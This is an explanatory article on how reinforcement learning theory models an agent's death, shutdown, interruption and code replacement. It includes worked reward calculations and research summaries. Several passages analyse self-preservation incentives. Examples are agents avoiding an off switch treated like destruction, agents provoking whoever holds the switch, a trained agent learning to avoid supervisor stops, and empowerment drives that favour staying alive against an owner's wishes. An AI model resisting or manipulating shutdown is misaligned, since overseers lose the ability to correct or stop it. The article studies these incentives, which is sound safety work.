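# How reinforcement learning theory models an agent's death, incapacitation and embeddedness

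## What it means for a reinforcement learning agent to end

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn by trial and error to collect reward. The agent may be a program that plays backgammon, a controller that sets the temperature of a vat of bacteria or a robot that picks up empty cans. The theory describes all of them with the same few parts, which suit a program playing a video game because the program keeps running whatever happens on the screen. They suit a physical machine less well because it can break, its owner can switch it off, and somebody may rewrite its software.

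Since the early 2010s, a few theorists have built models in which an agent can die or be incapacitated, and the choice of model strongly affects the results. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that shifting the range of rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which normally makes no difference, can turn an idealised agent that avoids certain death into one that seeks it.

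### The loop of action and percept

At each discrete time step, the agent sends an action to the environment, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a single-number reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts up to a given time. A policy is a rule that takes a history and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. An environment is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. Together, a policy and an environment determine the probability of every possible future.

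The modeller decides where the agent stops and the environment begins, and the usual choice leaves very little inside the agent. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. A robot's motors, joints and sensors therefore belong to the environment, as does the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs inside the robot.

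The value of a policy is the expected sum of future rewards. Over an unlimited future that sum may be infinite, so theorists usually discount rewards by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is a number below 1. A reward of 1 at every step then adds up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Theorists who study very general agents often also divide the sum by the total discount weight, which keeps the value between 0 and 1 if every reward is in that range. Discounting also determines how far ahead an ending can be and still affect a choice. When γ is 0.9, all rewards beyond 44 steps together carry at most one per cent of the weight, and when γ is 0.99, the same is true beyond 459 steps.

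A robot from the textbook's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows how the pieces work together. The robot collects cans, and its battery is either high or low. On a high charge it searches. On a low charge it can search again or go home to recharge, which earns nothing. (It can also sit and wait for cans, an option left out here.) If the battery runs flat, the robot shuts down until someone rescues it, at a reward of −3, and it then starts again on a high charge. Suppose that a successful search brings in one can, that a search on a high charge leaves the battery low half the time, that a search on a low charge runs it flat half the time, and that γ is 0.9. For the policy that recharges whenever the charge is low, the values satisfy

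V(high) = 1 + 0.9 × [½ V(high) + ½ V(low)]

V(low) = 0 + 0.9 × V(high)

and the solution is about 6.9 for the high state and 6.2 for the low one. The policy that always searches has a value of 1 in the high state and −1 in the low one, so recharging is much better. Now set the reward for a rescue to 0 instead of −3. Always searching becomes worth 7.25 from the low state, and the robot does better to run itself flat. The preference switches at a penalty of about 0.38. Nothing about the battery or the cans has changed, only the number that the designer attached to being stopped.

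### Markov and history-based environments

The can-collecting robot's environment is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto regard this as a requirement that the modeller include in the state everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. For each state and action, the probabilities of all possible outcomes sum to one, so some next state always follows.

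The history-based setting drops the condition, so the next percept may depend on everything that has happened. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 only when the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the current step number. One can always describe such an environment in terms of states by treating the whole history as the state. But then no state ever recurs, so algorithms that learn by revisiting states have no repeat visits to learn from.

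The difference matters for endings because much of the theory of Markov decision processes also assumes ergodicity. In the version Cohen and colleagues describe, some policy can get the agent from any state to any other. They observe that such an environment poses no real danger, since the agent can recover from every mistake. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), uses a stricter version, in which every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. Both versions rule out a state of permanent destruction. The thesis contrasts Atari games, where a player who loses starts the same game again, with a robot that drives off a cliff. The robot cannot learn from that mistake, and the reinforcement learning algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them.

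### AIXI

Much of the formal work on death concerns AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is. Each environment ν has an initial weight of 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes ν. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousand times the weight of one that takes 30. The weighted sum of these environments is the mixture, written ξ. As percepts arrive, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that gave those percepts a high probability. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward under ξ, given the history so far. No computer can run this procedure, but theorists use it to ask what an agent with unlimited computing power would do. In his thesis, Leike recommends reading it as a description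 of very capable AI with the details of the learning algorithm left out. The class of hypotheses also includes semimeasures, whose probabilities may sum to less than one, and this technicality has large consequences for death.

### Two assumptions in the standard set-up

The definitions above make two unstated assumptions. One is that the loop never stops. After every history and action, the environment's probabilities for the next percept sum to one, so there is always a next percept, and the value is an infinite sum of rewards.

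When an episode ends, such as a game of chess or a trip through a maze, the task resets and the learner keeps what it has learned. The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. Sutton and Barto treat episodic tasks as endless ones by modeling the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave and where every reward is zero.

A pair of exercises in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* shows why it matters whether the agent's interaction with its environment can end. Suppose a constant c is added to every reward. If the interaction never ends, the value of every policy rises by c/(1−γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the ranking of policies stays the same. If the interaction can end, a policy under which the agent lasts longer collects c more often, so the ranking may change. Martin and colleagues examine how the interaction stops.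 A policy takes as input a history that ends in a percept, so if the environment returns no percept, the agent cannot act and the interaction halts.

The other assumption is that nothing in the environment can alter the agent's policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the original AIXI treats its policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment". The agent can still learn, because its policy is a single function of the entire history and can give different actions at step 10 and at step 10,000. The assumption excludes events that replace this function with another one.

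Agents modelled in this way are dualistic, meaning that they stand outside the environment and interact with it only through actions and percepts. This assumption is accurate for a chess program but false for a robot whose computer is in the same physical world as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant's survey *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with Alexei, who plays a video game and never has to think about himself, and Emmy, who is inside the world she is trying to improve and is made of the same kind of parts as it is. The dualistic picture is still the usual one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard theory as treating policies as separate from the world they inhabit. As an alternative, *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) proposes an embedded agent that the environment's own dynamics simulate.

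A modeller can drop the assumption of an endless loop and keep dualism, or do the reverse. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview by Muehlhauser, the theorist Laurent Orseau pointed out that even a dualistic agent can predict that a falling anvil will kill it. The agent's body is part of the environment, so the agent can work out that after the impact it will receive no information or reward and its actions will do nothing. Its predictions go wrong when something affects the process that makes them, such as heat, a drug or an edit to the source code. A theory that drops only the endless loop therefore models the death of an agent whose reasoning stays intact until the last step.

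### Five kinds of ending

Ordinary language runs together several events that a model has to keep apart.

| Ending | What happens | Do percepts continue? | Does the same policy choose the actions afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | The agent ceases to exist | No | No |
| Incapacitation | The agent's actions no longer bring anything about | Yes | Yes, without effect |
| Replacement of code | Something in the environment rewrites the policy | Yes | No, another policy does |
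| Interruption | Someone or something overrides the agent's actions for a time | Yes | Yes, once the override is over |
| Shutdown | Someone else decides to stop the agent for good | No | No |

Some papers draw these distinctions differently. Cohen and colleagues leave "destruction" undefined because their theorem holds under any definition, but they offer two possible readings, either that all future rewards are 0 or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on the agent's actions. An agent in the second condition still receives percepts, possibly pleasant ones, so it counts as incapacitated in the table's terms. Martin and colleagues use "death" more strictly, to mean the end of all percepts and actions.

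"Incapacitated" also has a technical sense in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where it describes an agent that can no longer bring about its own destruction. After some point, no recognisable opportunity ever gives such an agent even a small fixed chance of destroying itself. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated because it cannot destroy itself. But they argue that an advanced agent in the real world has so many ways to destroy itself that it could lose all of them only by losing most of its ordinary abilities too.

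Replacing the agent's code raises a different problem. The hardware keeps running and rewards may keep arriving, perhaps larger than before, but another rule now picks the actions. The standard definition of value doesn't specify whether those rewards should count towards the value of the original policy, so the modeller has to decide. Tampering with memory is a related but milder change. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau describes work with Mark Ring on environments that can read and write the agent's record of its own history. The policy survives in this case, but it acts on a false record, and the agent generally seems to have trouble detecting the change.

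The word "shutdown" causes the most confusion. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that goes outside to fetch boxes. On half of its trips it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. The robot then goes back to work, so in the table's terms this is an interruption, not a shutdown. The can-collecting robot's flat battery is not a shutdown in the table's sense either, because nobody decided on it and it is temporary.

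Lasting shutdown raises the opposite problem, because models tend to represent it in the same way as destruction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) quotes Turner and colleagues' observation that an agent's Markov decision process "often represents agent shutdown with terminal states". A terminal state is also the natural way to represent a robot destroyed by falling off a cliff. If a model uses one terminal state for both outcomes and has nothing else to distinguish them, an agent that avoids the cliff will avoid the off switch for the same reason and to the same degree. To separate the two, a modeller has to add something, such as a person who decides whether to shut the agent down and whom the agent's actions can influence.

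### Three questions for any model

In formal terms, an agent preserves itself if its optimal policy gives up some reward to make an ending less likely. Comparing two values is enough to produce this behavior, without any instinct or fear, as when the robot recharges to avoid a penalty of 3.

An agent accepts being stopped, in the sense used here, if its optimal policy doesn't try to influence the decision to stop it. An agent with no drive to preserve itself may still fail this test. If ending is worth more to it than continuing, it has a reason to provoke whoever holds the switch into using it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore look for agents that "will not learn to prevent (or seek!) being interrupted".

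What risks does it take? Let a safe course have value S. Let a risky course have value R if the agent comes through and value D if it does not, and let p be the chance that it does not. An agent that maximises expected value takes the risk whenever

(1 − p) × R + p × D > S.

The designer may set D explicitly, or D may follow from another part of the mathematics without anyone choosing it. The agent also needs a value for p, and in an unfamiliar environment it may only be able to learn the true value by taking the risk.

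## Death as a final state with a fixed reward

The simplest way to model death in the standard theory is to keep the endless loop of interaction and represent the agent's destruction with Sutton and Barto's absorbing state, which leads only to itself and always gives zero reward. These zeros add nothing to the sum of rewards, discounted or not, so one definition of value covers tasks that end and tasks that don't.

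Death differs from the end of an ordinary episode because nobody resets the task afterwards. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) use "mortal" only for agents that face states with no reset from outside and no continuation within the agent's own model of the world. Because an agent reaches a death state only once, it can't average the results of many visits, as it can for the end of an ordinary episode, and it can't learn the state's value from anything it observes. The designer has to supply that value, and standard learning algorithms set it to zero before learning starts.

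Giving a dead agent zero reward is a design choice, because zero is good or bad only in comparison with the rewards for staying alive. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot in a maze receives −1 for every step before it escapes. Zero is the best reward available, so the robot learns to reach the absorbing state quickly. In another, a cart receives +1 for every step on which it keeps a pole balanced, which makes zero the worst reward, and the cart learns to delay the ending for as long as it can. With discounting, a reward of 0 per step and −1 for a fall teaches the cart the same thing. Both designers chose the rewards for staying alive with the zero in mind. Problems start when someone changes those rewards without reconsidering the zero.

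### When a risk of death is worth taking

If an agent receives reward r at every step of ordinary life and d at every step after death, the value of being alive is V_alive = r/(1−γ) and the value of being dead is V_dead = d/(1−γ). A designer can instead give a single reward when the agent enters the death state. With γ at 0.9, a one-off penalty of 20 is equivalent to a reward of −2 per step forever.

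Suppose the agent has one opportunity to take an action that adds a bonus b to the current reward and kills it with probability p before the next step. The two courses have these values:

Safe: r + γ V_alive

Risky: r + b + γ [(1−p) V_alive + p V_dead]

Subtracting the safe value from the risky one leaves b − γp(V_alive − V_dead). The agent should therefore take the risk when

b > γp(V_alive − V_dead).

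The term in brackets is what the agent could lose. It is multiplied by p because the loss is not certain, and by γ because the loss begins one step later.

If γ = 0.9, the live reward is 1, the death reward is 0 and the chance of dying is one in ten, then V_alive is 10, V_dead is 0, and the threshold for accepting a bonus is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. The agent therefore declines a bonus of 0.5, but it would accept the same bonus if the chance of death were below about 5.6 per cent.

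The answer does not change if the offer comes at every step. An agent that always accepts has a value V that satisfies V = 1.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 7.9, less than the 10 it gets by always declining. The bonus at which accepting becomes worthwhile is the same whether the agent accepts once or always. Raising γ to 0.99 raises the value of being alive to 100 and this threshold from 0.9 to 9.9, so an agent that gives more weight to the distant future needs a bonus eleven times as large to accept the same risk.

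### Shifting rewards and scaling them

If the designer subtracts 2 from every live reward and leaves the death reward at 0, the bonus stays at 0.5 because it is a difference between two rewards. But V_alive falls to −10 and the threshold becomes −0.9, so the agent now takes the risk. It would give up as much as 0.9 in reward for a one-in-ten chance of dying. If the designer also subtracts 2 from the death reward, V_dead becomes −20, the gap between life and death returns to 10, and the agent is as careful as before.

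| Change to the rewards | Live reward | Death reward | V_alive | V_dead | Bonus | Threshold | Takes the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
| Subtract 0.5 from live rewards only | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Subtract 2 from live rewards only | −1 | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.9 | Yes |
| Subtract 2 from all rewards | −1 | −2 | −10 | −20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No |
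| Multiply all rewards by 100 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 90 | No |

The agent's choice reverses when about 0.44 is subtracted from the live rewards, well before life becomes worse than death. Even after a subtraction of 0.5, every live reward is still positive and the agent still does better alive than dead. Adding 2 to just the live rewards raises the bonus threshold to 2.7, so the agent turns down bonuses of 1 or 2 that it would have accepted before.

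Multiplying every reward by a positive number never changes whether the agent prefers dying to living on, because it scales the value of each by the same factor. The designer can forget to multiply the death reward if it is zero, since it would stay zero anyway, but a death reward of −3 has to be multiplied too.

Some learning methods subtract the average reward from every reward to make learning easier, which can cause this harmful shift. In the example, the average reward while alive is 1, so the live reward and the threshold both become 0, and any positive bonus justifies any risk of death. Practitioners have therefore largely limited the technique to tasks that never end. Martin and colleagues' result about AIXI and negative rewards has the same cause, since the missing probability in their model acts like an absorbing state with zero reward.

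A 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues gives the size of the correction the designer left out. For any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, a designer can add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ without changing which policies are optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the theorem and adds a condition for tasks that end, usually met by setting Φ to zero at every absorbing terminal state. Subtracting 2 from each live reward is equivalent to setting Φ to 20 in every live state, because 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2. On the step into the death state, where Φ is zero, the correction is 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −20. A designer who adjusts only the live rewards subtracts 2 on that step instead of 20, which leaves the agent 18 better off for dying. With a one-in-ten chance of death, that 18 is worth 1.8 on average, which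 is why the threshold falls from 0.9 to −0.9.

Rewards learned from human preferences may be known only up to an added constant. A common way to learn them is to show people pairs of short clips of behavior, ask which clip they prefer, and fit rewards that predict their answers. If both clips have the same number of steps, adding a constant to every reward raises both totals equally and leaves the predictions unchanged. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that this shift can nevertheless change which policies are optimal. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) observes that when tasks vary in length, the arbitrary constant can determine whether ending is desirable. Both papers recommend treating the time after an ending as steps in an absorbing state with a reward of zero. The constant cannot shift the rewards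 for those steps, so people's comparisons between short and long clips determine the level of the rewards before the ending. Researchers also often force every task to run for the same number of steps, which hides the problem because the agent can no longer control when the task ends.

### Discounting as a chance of death

So far γ has expressed how much less a later reward counts, but it can also express the chance of surviving to receive it. This reading goes back to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games, in which two players move among a finite set of positions and one pays the other a reward in each round. *Exact Algorithms for Solving Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Koucký and colleagues, 2012) explains that Shapley's original payoff is a plain sum of rewards with no discounting. Shapley required the probabilities of moving on to another position to sum to less than one, and the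 remaining probability ended the game. Play is therefore certain to end eventually, and the sum stays finite. Shapley noted that the probabilities could instead sum to one if the rewards were discounted.

An agent that doesn't discount but dies with probability h at every step, whatever it does, receives the reward k steps ahead only if it survives k times in a row, which has probability (1−h)ᵏ. Its expected total is therefore the sum of each reward multiplied by (1−h)ᵏ, which is the ordinary discounted sum with γ = 1 − h. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a ten per cent chance of death per step and an average of ten rewards collected. The worked example above can also be read as describing an agent that doesn't discount and dies with probability 0.1 on a safe step and 0.19 on a risky one, and its threshold is still 0.9.

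A hazard like h gives the agent no reason to protect itself. Write the value of any action as

reward now + (1−h) × value of the next state + h × V_dead.

The last term is the same for every action, so the agent would behave identically whether the designer set V_dead to zero or to minus a million. The hazard does shorten the agent's horizon, which makes it less careful about dangers it can avoid. The agent with γ at 0.99 had a threshold of 9.9 for the one-in-ten gamble. If it also faces an unavoidable ten per cent chance of death at every step, with V_dead still at zero, its effective discount factor drops to 0.891 and its threshold to about 0.82. It now has much less future reward to lose, so it accepts a bonus of 1 that it would have refused before.

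An agent has an incentive to protect itself once its actions change the chance that the process ends. The mathematics barely changes. *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (2018) mentions that stopping probabilities that depend on the current state and the players' actions can be handled in a similar way, and credits Shapley with noticing this earlier. But policies now differ in how many rewards they can expect to collect, so the level of the rewards the agent receives while alive matters again.

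Reading γ as the probability of survival does not by itself fix the death reward at zero. Rewards stop at death under one interpretation of the discounted value, but continue under another. In *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games*, Gimbert and Zielonka (2010) describe a stopping game, which they attribute to Shapley, where a player receives nothing while play continues and a single reward when it stops, equal to the reward attached to the state where it stopped. They turn this into an endless game by giving each state an absorbing copy with the same reward, so an agent that stops in a state worth 1 goes on receiving 1 forever. The chance of stopping becomes the chance of moving into the copy, and the payoff becomes the long-run average reward.

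If the chance of stopping is the same in every state, the expected single payment equals (1−γ) times the ordinary discounted sum, so both versions favour the same policies. If the chance varies between states, the two versions can favour different policies. Adding a positive constant to the rewards an agent collects while alive favours policies that keep it alive longer, whereas adding the constant to the single payment raises every policy's payoff by the same amount, because play stops exactly once. An agent that receives only the single payment therefore has a reason to be in a good state when it stops, but no reason to prolong its life just to collect more rewards.

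Survival probability is a good interpretation of γ only where the process ends with a probability of about 1 − γ at each step. Few people who set γ to 0.99 believe that their robot has a one per cent chance of being destroyed at each step. They may be using γ to represent an interest rate, or only to keep an infinite sum finite. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) calls discounting problematic in environments that have no inherent notion of it.

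### What could justify a particular death reward

One argument for a reward of zero after death is that, without discounting, any other constant reward per step would add up to infinity. This makes zero convenient, but it is no reason to think zero is right for any particular robot.

A better argument appeals to what the rewards measure. If a reward of 1 means one can collected, then zero per step is accurate for a wrecked robot, which collects no cans. But that counts only cans, and the owner may also have to pay for the wreck, or may put another robot to work the next day. If a replacement costs the equivalent of 50 cans and then carries on as the old robot would have, V_dead is V_alive − 50, and the threshold for the one-in-ten gamble is 0.9 × 0.1 × 50 = 4.5, however anyone shifts the live rewards. Defining death relative to life removes the problem of the arbitrary zero. *Models of human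 preference for learning reward functions* raises a related doubt about its own remedy. If ending one task frees the agent for others with high rewards, the people who compare clips may not be treating the time afterwards as worth nothing.

Game theorists have long required the modeller to state the payoff for ending a game. In the games that Hugh Everett introduced, as Hansen and colleagues describe them, players receive nothing during play. Each way of ending has a payoff fixed in advance, and a game that never ends has a payoff of zero. Similarly, an agent's designer can assign a crash, a deliberate shutdown and a completed job to separate absorbing states with different payoffs.

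Engineers who work on safety usually start from the behavior they want and calculate the penalty that produces it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), every unsafe state is absorbing and pays −C for ever. The argument compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that can follow a safe one. After an unsafe action the agent may collect the highest possible reward, r_max, for up to H steps before it reaches the unsafe state. After a safe action it can stay safe for ever and collect at least the lowest possible reward, r_min, at each step. The safe action is certain to be worth more if

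C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, a disaster that arrives within 10 steps requires a C of about 1.9. If it can take 44 steps, C has to exceed 102, because discounting shrinks the penalty to about a hundredth by then. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that, in a broader class of systems, the required penalty also grows exponentially with the time to failure and can be extremely large for a short-sighted agent. It has to be larger still if the agent can keep collecting rewards after the failure.

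A penalty can also be too small because the agent receives negative reward for as long as it stays alive. *ROSARL* (2023) gives an example in which every step has a reward of −1 and the agent should reach a goal, but can also end the episode by entering an unsafe state. If each one-step attempt to reach the goal succeeds one time in ten, the agent needs 10 steps on average, for a total reward of −10. Entering the unsafe state takes one step, so the agent prefers it unless the penalty there, added to that step's −1, is more than 9. *ROSARL* looks for the smallest penalty that makes an optimal agent minimise its chance of ever reaching an unsafe state, and proves a bound on it.

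Such a penalty exists in a finite environment with known dynamics, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare and the differences between their chances of disaster cannot be arbitrarily small. Where risks can be arbitrarily small, no finite penalty makes an agent refuse all of them. By the risk rule, the agent in the worked example refuses a bonus of 0.5 at a one-in-ten chance of death if the death reward is below about 0.44. At one in a thousand the death reward has to be below −54, and at one in a million below −55,000. An infinite penalty also fails if every action carries some chance of death, because every action is then worth minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing. A death reward determines how much gain justifies a given risk, so a designer who wants a flat prohibition has to impose it by other means.

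Christov-Moore and colleagues propose a drive whose definition fixes the value of death. They want agents to maximise empowerment, an information-theoretic measure of how much an agent's actions can influence the variety of future states. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment there is zero. It can never be negative, which means that no state is worse than death and nobody can introduce a shift without noticing. However, an agent built this way has some reason to stay alive as long as it has any influence left, whatever its owner would prefer. Empowerment is also zero for an agent that still receives percepts but can no longer affect anything, so this measure gives incapacitation and destruction the same value.

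## Experiments on how the value of ending changes behaviour

The designers of the maze robot and the pole-balancing cart set the rewards for staying alive by hand. In imitation learning, the algorithm infers these rewards from demonstrations. They may come out all positive or all negative, while the reward after the episode ends stays at zero.

### Learned rewards and the absorbing state

In adversarial imitation learning, a classifier estimates the probability D that a state-action pair came from an expert rather than the learner, and the learner earns more reward for pairs with a higher D. Two common formulas for the reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed that the choice between them can determine whether the learner finishes its task.

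Their example has two ordinary states and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy takes a detour, returning from the second state to the first before it finishes. Under the positive formula, a fully trained classifier gives a reward of about 0.30 for the step from the first state to the second, 0.48 for the step to the goal and almost nothing for the step back, which the expert never takes. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77 and the detour earns 1.06, so the learner earns more by taking the detour than by imitating the expert. The negative formula causes the opposite error. Every step has a negative reward, so a walking robot gains by falling over early and ending the episode.

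Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by having the classifier score the absorbing state too. They mark that state with an extra variable and add it to the end of both the expert's and the learner's episodes, so its reward is learned instead of automatically zero. In the example, any reward above about 0.15 per step after the goal makes the direct route better, because that route reaches the goal two steps sooner. If the expert never falls but the learner does, the state after a fall appears only in the learner's episodes, so the classifier gives it a low reward.

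They also tested how well an always-positive reward works by itself on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. An untrained classifier fixed at D = 0.5 gave the agent the same positive reward at every step, and the agent saw no demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat an agent that had copied the expert's actions directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm has learned a good reward. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as quickly as possible, the same reward formula failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations, while the repaired algorithm learned the task.

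*Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) warns that positive rewards can keep a robot from ever completing a manipulation task. It describes a remedy from Watson and colleagues (2023), who put an upper bound on the learned reward and subtract it, making every reward negative. This works where only success ends an episode, but a robot that can also end the episode by falling would have a reason to fall.

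### Timeouts mistaken for death

Researchers usually train agents in short episodes so that the agents experience many different situations. For example, a program might stop a simulation after 1,000 steps and start another, even though the simulated robot is still upright. The learning algorithm then needs a value for what would have come next.

Many algorithms learn by bootstrapping: they move their estimate of a state's value towards the reward just received plus γ times the current estimate for the next state. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that a common mistake is to drop the second term at a timeout, as if the agent had died. If the task has no time limit of its own, the target should be

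r at a true ending,

r + γV(s′) at every other step, including a timeout.

The error can be large. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 per step and could continue forever. With γ at 0.99, every state is worth 100. If training episodes stop after 300 steps and the robot can't tell how many steps have passed, it appears to face a 1-in-300 chance of death at each step, and its estimate settles at about 75 instead of 100. This has the same effect as the unavoidable hazard in the previous section, except that this hazard exists only in the training program.

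In one of Pardo and colleagues' tests, an agent moved around a grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move gave a reward of -1, and episodes stopped after three steps. An agent that treated timeouts as endings learned to go to the nearest goal. An agent trained with the corrected target learned to head for the goal worth 50, even from cells where it was too far away to reach in one episode. On Hopper, an agent trained with the correction in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

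Some tasks have a real deadline, so the agent's observations need to include the time left. A Hopper agent that observed the time left learned to throw itself forward just before the end, because falling after the last step does not reduce its reward. Pardo and colleagues also built a task in which a car is stuck in a queue and receives a reward of 1 for reaching an exit. Staying in the queue moves the car forward 50 per cent of the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but causes a crash, which ends the episode, 10 per cent of the time. If the car is one place from the exit with one step left, overtaking succeeds with probability 0.8 and waiting with probability 0.5. With two steps left, waiting first is slightly better, at 0.9 against 0.88 (assuming that the car otherwise stays where it is). The agent that observed the time left learned to adjust its risks in this way.

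*Gymnasium* (2024) describes a standard interface between learning algorithms and simulated environments, with separate signals for termination, when the environment reaches a final state, and truncation, when time runs out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this distinction "the most consequential implementation detail" in the field.

An emergency stop is not clearly a termination or a truncation. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, studied agents that learn from a supervisor who can stop them. In one test, they took a policy that could already land a simulated spacecraft and trained it further with no reward or penalty for being stopped, recording each stop as a termination. The agent learned to avoid being stopped and its rate of successful landings collapsed, although the training should have left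 the policy unchanged. A termination cuts off all later rewards, and that loss outweighed everything else. The researchers therefore record a stop as a truncation, so the next state keeps its value and the only loss from a stop is the penalty the designer chose.

A designer can also use this effect deliberately. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that breaks a safety rule continues to act, but the algorithm multiplies its discount factor for that step by exp(−λc), where c measures the violation and λ sets its importance. If λc is 0.1, the agent loses about a tenth of its future value, as if it had taken a ten per cent risk of death. This deters the agent only if its future value is positive.

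### Deaths left out of the calculation

The reverse mistake is to ignore a real death. In contrastive reinforcement learning, an agent learns to reach goals from its own past behaviour. For each action, the algorithm picks a state that the agent later reached, favouring nearer states, and treats it as a goal that the action helped to achieve. If a robot falls after 10 steps, the algorithm has only 10 later states to pick from. The usual method rescales their probabilities to sum to one, so those 10 steps count as much as 500 steps of steady walking.

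With γ at 0.99, the probabilities before rescaling sum to 0.096 for the robot that fell and 0.993 for the one that kept walking. Rescaling them to sum to 1 therefore multiplies the short run's probabilities by about ten. In *Arrive and Survive*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) call the sum before rescaling the survival mass, and show that robots trained without it often reach the goal and then crash. Their main correction estimates each action's survival mass and adds its logarithm to the action's score.

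The comparison covered 12 simulated tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The average time spent at the goal rose on all 12, although the gains were modest on three. A four-legged robot averaged 684 steps there, up from 277, and a humanoid that had to avoid pitfalls averaged 474, up from 8. On five tasks, the added safety came with a fall in the share of episodes in which the robot reached the goal at least once.

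### Pessimism about unseen data

An agent can also learn to avoid endings even when its rewards give it no reason to. Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent only on a fixed set of recorded data. The agent cannot test what an unrecorded action would do, so most algorithms are pessimistic and give such actions a low value.

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents, many of them with deliberately wrong rewards. These were zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true reward with its sign reversed. On several Hopper datasets, agents trained on these rewards stayed upright longer and performed better than the policies that had collected the data. A few outscored agents trained on the true reward.

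Pessimism penalises the agent for leaving the data, much as a death penalty would penalise it for dying. Li, Misra and colleagues proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm comes close to maximising the given reward under the constraint of staying within the recorded states and actions. Hopper's recordings stop when the robot falls, so the longest ones show the best hopping. The agent can therefore stay within the data for long only by hopping well. The experimenters also removed the final transitions from this data when they used wrong rewards. If they had kept the falls and assigned a value of zero after each one, an agent with reversed and mostly negative rewards would have had a reason to fall.

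The effect depends on the data. In the recordings of a simulated cheetah, every episode lasts 1,000 steps, and agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than agents that copied the data. Varied datasets also weakened the effect, because they contain many ways to stay within the data, including bad ones. One popular algorithm failed almost completely when trained with wrong rewards on a walking robot.

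"Survival" in this research means staying in situations that are familiar from the data, and these may include an ending. In one grid example, the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. Pessimism leads it to the key because the key is an absorbing state, where it can stay forever. By the same reasoning, if a dataset contained many shutdowns and showed what followed, pessimism would give an agent no particular reason to avoid them.

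### Agents that value future freedom of action

Some agents have no external reward. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022) introduced the maximum occupancy principle in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*. Under this principle, an agent tries to keep its future behavior as varied as possible. In the simplest version, the reward for an action is minus the logarithm of its probability under the agent's policy. The average reward at a step is then the entropy of the policy, which is highest when the agent picks among many actions with equal probability. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, says this inverts the usual picture, since food and other rewards become means of staying alive to explore.

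A dead agent has only one action, staying dead, which it takes with probability 1. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so death has a value of zero. Entropy, like empowerment, can't be negative, so no state has a lower value.

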